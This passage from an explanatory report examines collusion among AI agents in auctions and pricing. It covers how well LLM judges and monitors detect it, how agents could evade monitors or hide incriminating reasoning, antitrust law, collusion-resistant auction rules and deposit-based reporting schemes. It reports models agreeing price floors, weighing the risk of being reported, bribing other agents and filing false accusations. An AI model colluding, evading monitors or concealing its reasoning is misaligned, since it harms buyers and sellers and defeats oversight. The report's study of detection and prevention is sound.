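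Some of the rise in judge scores may therefore come from harmless planning. The judge's scale gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents more room to talk.

Coalition advantage doesn't transfer directly to auctions either. Suppose A and B form the ring in a first-price auction, where A bids 51, B stays out, and C bids 50. B could have made 28 by bidding 52, so its regret is 28. A and C couldn't have done better, so their regret is zero. The coalition's average regret is 14 and its advantage is −14, as if the ring had hurt its own members. The calculation leaves out the seller, who bears the loss, and any payment from A to B. It also requires knowing who belongs to the coalition, which is usually what an investigator of a real auction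 is trying to find out.

### How reliable are automated judges?

Nakamura and colleagues had three people rate 36 conversations without knowing which experiment each came from. They then compared the judge's ranking and each person's ranking with the combined ranking of the other two people. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Question | Judge | Individual person |
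|---|---|---|
| Did the agents collude? | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did they try to tamper with others' decisions? | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Did they plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate? | 0.57 | 0.53 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but 36 conversations are too few to show that the judge is as good as a person, especially on the second question. Nakamura and colleagues also chose equal numbers of conversations with low, medium and high scores. Ranking such a mixture is easier than finding a few bad conversations among thousands of honest ones. An operator also can't work out from a good ranking how many honest agents it would accuse at a given threshold. A smaller judge model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave lower scores to the same kind of material, so an operator that changes its judge would have to set the threshold again.

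Judges also miss cases. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested them on a card game in which the colluding players didn't discuss their scheme openly. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive runs, even after seeing examples of collusion from another task. With so few runs, its true detection rate could be from about a third to three quarters. In another simulation, where agents began to collude without being told to, they put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A better judge wouldn't help much there, because the transcripts contain so little evidence of collusion.

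A narrower question should reduce false alarms. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies pairs of agents that check each other's work, and uses a judge prompt by Shi and colleagues to detect two-sided arrangements. One agent must promise to approve the other's work and get the same promise in reply, or propose a rule for both that the other explicitly agrees to, so two unrelated promises don't count.

In an auction, this test would flag a seller who offered to hold at 70 if another seller did and got agreement, but not two sellers who each announced that they wouldn't go below 70. It would miss a seller who read the offer, said nothing and raised its price.

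Even an imperfect monitor can disrupt a coalition. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents to collude and had a monitor read their private channel and post anything it flagged where the whole team could see it. Across 40 paired runs, average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Because every pair was told to collude, the test doesn't measure false alarms. The monitor's instructions were also broad enough that it could flag the harmless message about avoiding duplicates. Agents from separate firms could respond to such a monitor by moving their conversation elsewhere.

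### Why stated reasoning is incomplete evidence

An agent's stated reasoning can be strong evidence of collusion. Before accepting a price deal in Andon Labs' vending simulation, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion. An investigator who found such reasoning in a company's logs would have little need to screen for collusion by other means.

But a lack of incriminating messages or reasoning does little to show that agents aren't colluding. Q-learning programs keep prices high without writing anything. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 agents charged high prices but hardly ever mentioned price wars in their plans. An agent may also have reasons it doesn't write down, or may write less if its owner trains it to avoid incriminating phrases. Research cited by Rose and colleagues found that monitoring written reasoning is fragile under this kind of training pressure.

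Incriminating text can also mislead. The Gemini agents that never changed their unprofitable opening price wrote about cooperation in their notes. Someone who read only the notes would have mistaken them for a successful cartel.

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested monitors of models' internal states in simulated auctions. But *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) warns that such monitors may mostly detect an instruction to collude rather than the decision to follow it.

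### What the law needs to know

Messages matter in court because they can show an agreement, which bid rigging normally requires. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "meeting of the minds". If two agents keep their prices high only because each expects the other to retaliate, they may harm buyers without anyone breaking the law. Tai concludes that such conduct may be difficult or impossible to prosecute.

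Prosecutors therefore weigh the evidence differently from economists, because they need to prove an agreement. A written agreement can give them that proof even if it costs nobody anything, whereas hidden collusion may leave none despite costing the victim money. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and immediately undercut it, customers lost very little, but if three managers had exchanged those messages, the agreement itself would have been the offence.

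Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, applied this requirement to software in *Old Crime, New Code* in May 2026. Many cases, he explained, involve a hub, such as a pricing service, that deals separately with several competitors. To bring a criminal case, prosecutors have to show that the competitors agreed with each other, not just that they shared a hub. For example, the competitors might have taken part on the understanding that each one's confidential data would help set the others' prices.

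Courts have divided along this line. In December 2024, a court in Seattle let a price-fixing case against the software company Yardi go ahead. Two other courts dismissed cases about hotel pricing software, one against Cendyn and one against Caesars Entertainment, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels. In November 2025, the Justice Department settled a civil case against RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data that is at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor oversees it.

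By this reasoning, two bidders who happen to use the same language model haven't colluded. A finding of collusion would be more likely if each gave the model confidential information about its bids and knew that the other was doing so and relying on the results.

Glad also argued that software makes collusion easier to prove, because every automated bid and every language model query leaves a record. More people, including engineers and account managers, are also likely to know about it. In January 2026, the department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information that led to bid-rigging charges over online used-car auctions. But logs help only if the agents wrote something down and an investigator knows whose logs to demand.

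Agents that make deals on their own raise a harder problem. In Glad's view, intent lies with the people who choose to use and rely on a system, and depends on what they knew. A manager who told an agent to arrange a price floor would clearly risk being held liable, and so might one who read about the deal in the logs and left the agent running. The risk is less clear for a manager who asked only for higher profit and never learned of the deal. Glad said the speech didn't preview any charging theory. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* that the department had not yet brought a criminal antitrust case involving an algorithmic pricing tool.

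If liability depends on what a firm knew, firms may also have a reason not to read their agents' logs. The OECD suggests that authorities may need to assess how a firm designed and supervised its system, rather than rely only on explicit intent. It adds that responsibility is harder to assign when agents act independently.

British law reaches somewhat further. The Competition Act covers agreements and also "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination between firms. In its March 2026 guidance, *AI and collusion*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that agents could in theory learn to coordinate tacitly without human instruction. The CMA can also open a market investigation and impose remedies without proving that firms reached any understanding, which might allow it to act on tacit collusion that prosecutors can't pursue. In October 2026, the CMA and three other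 British regulators published the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to test how differently worded prompts affect the models, and to consider explicitly instructing them not to collude. There is good support for testing prompts, since a single clause changed how low GPT-4 bid in Fish and colleagues' auctions. The pricing experiments showed that instructions not to collude are a weak safeguard on their own.

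## Which auction rules make collusion and shilling unprofitable

Auction rules that stop one kind of cheating often make another easier. A second-price auction keeps simple learning programs bidding competitively, but it helps bidding rings and lets a seller who sees the bids profit from shills. First-price and Dutch auctions remove most of the gain from shilling, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs learned to bid low in first-price auctions.

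In the table, a format is strong against a threat if the threat is unprofitable, and weak if it can be profitable. The theorems mostly assume a single sale to bidders who know what the item is worth to them. The first four rows cover auctions of one item.

| Format | Explicit ring | Tacit collusion | Shill bids | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Weak (theorem) | Strong against simple learners (experiment) | Weak if the seller sees the bids (theorem) | Strong (theorem) |
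| English | Weak (theorem) | Weak among pairs of people bidding on two items (experiment); software unknown | Strong with the best reserve, unless the seller knows the values (theorem) | Strong (theorem) |
| First-price | Strong in a single auction, unless a ring centre places the bids (theorem) | Weak (experiment) | Strong if the bids and the number of bidders stay secret (theorem) | Strong, unless the seller settles ties at random (theorem) |
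| Dutch | Same as first-price (theorem) | Weak with few bidders (experiment) | Strong (theorem) | Same as first-price (theorem) |
| VCG, several items | Weak (theorem) | Unknown | Weak if the seller sees the bids (theorem) | Weak (theorem) |
| Posted price | Strong if there are enough items for everyone (theorem) | Strong if the price never responds to demand (theorem) | Strong (theorem) | Weak if buyers outnumber items (theorem) |

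The ratings for tacit collusion are the least reliable, because they depend on the bidders' software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low first-price revenue to specific implementations of Q-learning with identical bidders. In Fish and colleagues' first-price auctions, changing one clause in GPT-4's instructions turned competitive bids into low ones.

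### Why ruling out rings leads to posted prices

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, study which rules make collusion unprofitable even when the colluding bidders can pay each other. They call a rule t-truthful if no group of up to t bidders can raise its combined profit by lying, whatever everyone else bids. For any t of 2 or more, they prove that only posted prices qualify, where each bidder gets a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone else's bid.

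In a second-price auction, for example, suppose B values the block of computing time at 80 and loses to A, who pays 80. If B bids 79 instead, B still loses, but A pays 1 less and can give B half of the saving. The same is true of any rule that lets one bidder's bid affect another's profit. Because a truthful bid is already B's best choice, a tiny change costs B almost nothing, and if A gains more than B loses, they can share the difference. Goldberg and Hartline extend this to large changes by splitting them into k small steps. If collusion is unprofitable at every step, A's total benefit can't exceed a fixed amount divided by k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the benefit must be zero.

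A weaker standard requires only that no group can collude to make one member better off without making another worse off. Goldberg and Hartline show that this gives little protection when agents can pay each other. Suppose a provider must recover $100 and splits the cost equally among everyone willing to pay a full share. One agent values the service at $0.99, 98 agents value it at $1, and one values it at $100. If all are honest, the last agent pays the whole $100 and gains nothing. If the first agent claims a value of $1, everyone gets the service for $1. The first agent loses a cent and the last gains $99, so a small payment from the last agent to the first makes the lie profitable for both.

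In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) reach a similar result for blockchain transaction fees. They consider only collusion in which every participant would willingly join and has no reason to lie. With one bidder, the truthful rules that resist such collusion are exactly the posted prices that aren't too high.

If the seller knows only that bidders' values lie between 1 and 100, no pricing rule that ignores all bids can guarantee more than about 22% of what the best single price would have earned.

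### What a posted price costs

A seller that knows the distribution of values loses much less. Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform between 0 and 1. At a posted price p, the item sells unless both values are below p, so average revenue is

p(1 − p²)

With two bidders, the seller's expected revenue from a posted price p is highest when 1 − 3p² = 0, which gives p = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The seller then earns about 0.385 on average. The optimal auction against honest bidders, with a reserve of 0.5, earns 5/12, or about 0.417. The posted price therefore earns about 8% less and leaves the item unsold a third of the time instead of a quarter. The same calculation gives a loss of about 13% with five or ten bidders and 4% with a hundred.

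Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, proves that 0.385 is also the most a seller can guarantee against a ring that lasts for many auctions and maximises its members' combined profit. But a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.577 guarantees the same amount, because the ring can't pay less than the reserve. If the bidders are honest, the auction earns 0.410. The threat of a ring therefore doesn't justify a posted price, which is worth the lost revenue only if the seller also has to worry about learning programs or reassure buyers about shills.

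### When the ring forms

Goldberg and Hartline's standard has to hold even if ring members know each other's values, but they often don't, and the seller can take advantage of that. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) gives the example of a buyer hiring one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the buyer pays the higher of the two costs, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers collude, the one that agrees to lose bids 1, so the buyer pays 1.

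In Che and Kim's version, the lower ask still wins, but the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing supplier, who then pays the winner its ask. Suppliers with costs of 0.3 and 0.6 would ask for 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier does the job for 0.6, and the other keeps the remaining 0.067. The suppliers can't get more from the buyer by colluding, because the buyer pays 2/3 whatever they ask for. They also can't gain by reassigning the job, since the cheaper supplier already does it.

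The scheme works only if the suppliers commit to taking part before they collude. When both costs are above 2/3, which happens one time in nine, the suppliers jointly lose money, so a ring that compared costs beforehand would not take part. The suppliers must also tolerate risk and have cash. For example, if the costs are 0.8 and 0.9, the losing supplier pays out 0.1 more than it receives.

Pavlov (2008), in *Auction design in the presence of collusion*, designs a rule for selling an item to two bidders that still works if they form a ring beforehand. A bidder that stays out pays nothing. If only one takes part, it gets the item and pays the seller 5/9. If both take part, the higher bidder gets the item and pays its bid to the loser, and the loser pays the seller 5/9.

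When two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, each takes part if its value is above 1/2 and bids one third of its value plus 13/36. If the values are 0.9 and 0.6, the bids are 0.661 and 0.561. The winner pays its bid and gains 0.239, the loser receives 0.106, and the seller gets 0.556, or 5/9. The item sells three quarters of the time, so average revenue is 5/9 × 3/4 = 5/12, the same as in the optimal auction.

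A ring would prefer to buy only when at least one value is above 5/9. But bidders with high values would then earn less than they do by bidding honestly, so they would refuse to join. *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) finds that the seller can earn as much as without collusion if at least one bidder is outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if there is a substantial chance that the item goes unsold.

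In Wu's setting, Pavlov's rule no longer stops the ring, because members accept a bad result in one auction if the ring is profitable on average. The table compares average revenue from two bidders with uniform values. Under the rule in the second row, each bidder pays an entry fee of 5/24 and they bid against each other, with the bids going to the rival. This rule's figures for early and lasting rings assume that the bidders stay away when neither value reaches the combined fee.

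| Rule | Honest bidders | Ring forms after joining | Ring forms before joining | Lasting ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, reserve 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Entry fees | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Pavlov's rule | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.384 |
| Second-price, reserve 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Posted price 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

Pavlov's rule invites shilling, even though it looks best on these figures. Suppose the only real bidder values the item at 0.9. That bidder should pay 0.556, but if the seller poses as a second bidder and bids low, the real bidder pays its own bid of 0.661 to the loser, who is the seller. The rule also depends on bidders working out an unusual equilibrium, which language models may be unable to do if they misapply the second-price rule when it is reworded.

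### When there aren't enough items for everyone

If more buyers accept a posted price than there are items and the seller chooses among them at random, a ring can improve its chances of getting an item by having members who don't want one at that price ask for one anyway. A single bidder can do the same by using extra names.

*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) shows that overbidding of this kind hurts honest bidders but leaves the seller's revenue unchanged, so a seller that monitors only its revenue won't notice it.

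Their alternative uses a classifier, a program that predicts which bidders are colluding. The seller uses the bids of those classified as honest to set one price for everybody, serves those bidders first and offers any remaining items to the suspected colluders. To stop bidders from lowering their own price, the program starts at the lowest bid and works upward. The final price is at least as high as every bid the program has used, so a bidder whose bid helped set the price can't win.

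Kudva and colleagues simulated sales of ten items to 110 bidders. When 90% of the bidders colluded, VCG revenue fell to 49% of its level under honest bidding when bidders' values were uniformly distributed, and to 39% when they were exponentially distributed, with a few bidders having very high values. With a perfect classifier, the new rule kept at least 93% of the revenue from honest bidding in the uniform case and at least 80% in the exponential case.

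Even a classifier that flipped a coin for each bidder was useful. Kudva and colleagues measured revenue, total value and the value that honest bidders received, each as a percentage of its level in an honest VCG auction. With uniformly distributed values, the lowest result on any of the three measures, at any level of collusion, was 80% for the coin-flip version, 49% for VCG and 24% for an ordinary posted price.

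Falsely accusing an honest bidder does more harm than missing a colluder. The accused bidder has to compete with the ring's inflated bids for whatever is left, while a colluder who passes as honest can push the price down only as far as the honest bids allow. The difference matters because the Ethereum data suggest that screens can produce many false alarms.

### Reserve prices, extra bidders, secrecy and randomness

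A higher reserve price protects the seller from bidding rings and prevents learning programs from winning with very low bids. However, it shuts out buyers with low values, and the seller can lose sales if it overestimates demand. If values are uniform between 0 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 1, a reserve of 0.577 sells the item only about 7% of the time.

Adding bidders protects the seller but hurts existing bidders, who face more competition. Kudva and colleagues prove that if a VCG auction gains as many honest bidders as it has colluders, total value is on average at least as high as if all the original bidders had been honest. Similar reasoning applies to revenue when a single item is sold. If three of five bidders form a ring, adding three honest bidders brings the number of honest bidders to five, and the price can't fall below the second-highest of those five bids.

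Adding bidders also lowered the prices that language-model sellers charged, though not always to the competitive level. The added bidders have to be independent rather than existing bidders using new names.

Who secrecy protects depends on what the seller hides. Hiding the number of bidders protects buyers in a first-price auction from fake rivals, while hiding the winner's name protects the seller from bidding rings. Hiding bids can protect either side, depending on whether the bidders' software remembers past rounds. Secrecy also makes honest bidders learn more slowly and makes it harder for them to check what the seller tells them. A platform that withholds records from bidders can still keep them in full for auditors, since most screening tests need every bid.

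Randomness can make a rule hard for a small ring to manipulate. Goldberg and Hartline use it to sell goods that the seller can copy freely, such as access to software. For each possible price, the seller counts the bids at or above it and rounds the count down to a step on a randomly placed scale. The seller then charges the price that would earn the most based on the rounded counts. If each step is twice the one before and 1,000 bids reach a price, five colluders can change the rounded count at that price about 1.4% of the time. With 20 bids, that rises to 74%. The rule therefore protects large sales, but rounding reduces revenue. If the possible prices also double at each step, the seller can be sure of only a quarter of what the best single price would earn.

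Randomness can also help colluders. In one of Goldberg and Hartline's examples, bidder 1 faces a price of 10, and bidder 2 pays 10 if bidder 1 bids at least 10 but only 1 otherwise. Without side payments, bidder 1 won't give up a profitable purchase to help bidder 2. Now suppose both value the item at 11 and a coin flip assigns the roles. Honest bidding earns each of them 1. If both bid 2, one gets the item for 1 and the other gets nothing, so each earns 5 on average without side payments.

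### Deposits and rewards for reporting

A platform can also pay ring members to report each other. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports a ring before the ring does any damage pays a second deposit of the same size. The system's manager then watches the accused agents. If they act as the report predicted, the reporter receives their deposits and gets its second deposit back. If they don't, the reporter loses its second deposit. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and cryptography hides who made it.

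The agents in the study share tasks rather than bid for them. In the simulations, ten agents chose from 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each, and between two and five of them colluded, either by monopolising tasks or by physically blocking other agents. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5% of the tasks. Two colluders who blocked others cut this to 62.3%, and a valid report of the collusion restored it to 70.5%. But Liu and colleagues built a whistleblower into each of those runs, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would choose to report.

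Runs in which language models decided whether to collude are more informative. At a temperature of zero, all three models always colluded if there was no deposit. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. At a temperature of 0.5, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only at a deposit of 2,500. At a temperature of 1, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring all three models' collusion rates close to zero. An honest agent earned about 7,000 in a run, so the largest of these deposits would tie up more than half its income.

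Anonymity and rewards both reduced collusion. Removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000, and removing the reward raised the GPT model's rate from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500. Without a reward, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000.

Liu and colleagues also tried the scheme with two robot arms competing for blocks and a robot car that could get in their way. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to get in the other arm's way, and the car got the arms to bid for its help. Under the scheme, the models controlling the robots declared that they wouldn't collude, and several offered to report others.

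In theory, the scheme needs much larger deposits than the experiments used. Liu and colleagues prove that reporting pays better than colluding if the deposit is at least half the total net profit from all the tasks. For 1,000 tasks paying 100 each, that is nearly 50,000 if the tasks cost little to do. Smaller deposits worked with the three models tested, but other models may behave differently.

Frequent auctions would need large deposits too. In the ring of A and B, each gains 15 per auction. At a discount factor of 0.99, membership is worth 15/(1 − 0.99) = 1,500 to B, so A's deposit would have to be at least that large for B to report. That is almost 19 times the 80 A would pay for one block without a ring, and honest agents would have to put up the same deposit. Anonymity also fails in a ring of two, because the member who didn't report knows who did. Agents that collude tacitly have no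 agreement to report.

### Using reports against honest agents

An agent might accuse honest rivals to collect their deposits. If it accuses k agents, it wins k deposits when the manager believes it and loses one when the manager doesn't. Lying is profitable on average if the chance of being believed is more than 1/(k + 1). This threshold falls from one half for one victim to one tenth for nine, so the manager should demand stronger evidence for accusations against larger groups. A principal can't profit by reporting its own false names, because the reward comes out of those names' deposits.

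In Liu and colleagues' simulations, agents that made false reports ended with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest agents. But the manager rejected every false report, so the simulations don't show how often a manager would make mistakes.

The manager would be likely to make mistakes in an auction, because honest agents can behave in ways that look like collusion. It accepts a report if the accused agents act as the report predicts, and an accuser may be able to predict their actions even when there is no ring. For example, a rival that knew the Gemini sellers tended to open at 3.00 could have reported an agreement to charge that price, and the manager would have accepted the report in runs where the sellers never changed their price. Requiring reports to include messages from the platform's own logs would prevent this, but it would miss rings that communicated elsewhere.

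Asking other agents to confirm a report is also risky, because they may be colluding. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) examines payments that make honest ratings worthwhile in groups of 5 to 25 raters. Once the share of colluding raters passes a threshold, the cost of these payments rises exponentially and most of these schemes become impractical.

A false report can benefit the accuser even without a reward. If the platform serves suspected colluders last, as in Kudva and colleagues' design, an accuser that casts suspicion on its rivals improves its own chance of getting a scarce item. The reporting deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh that gain too.
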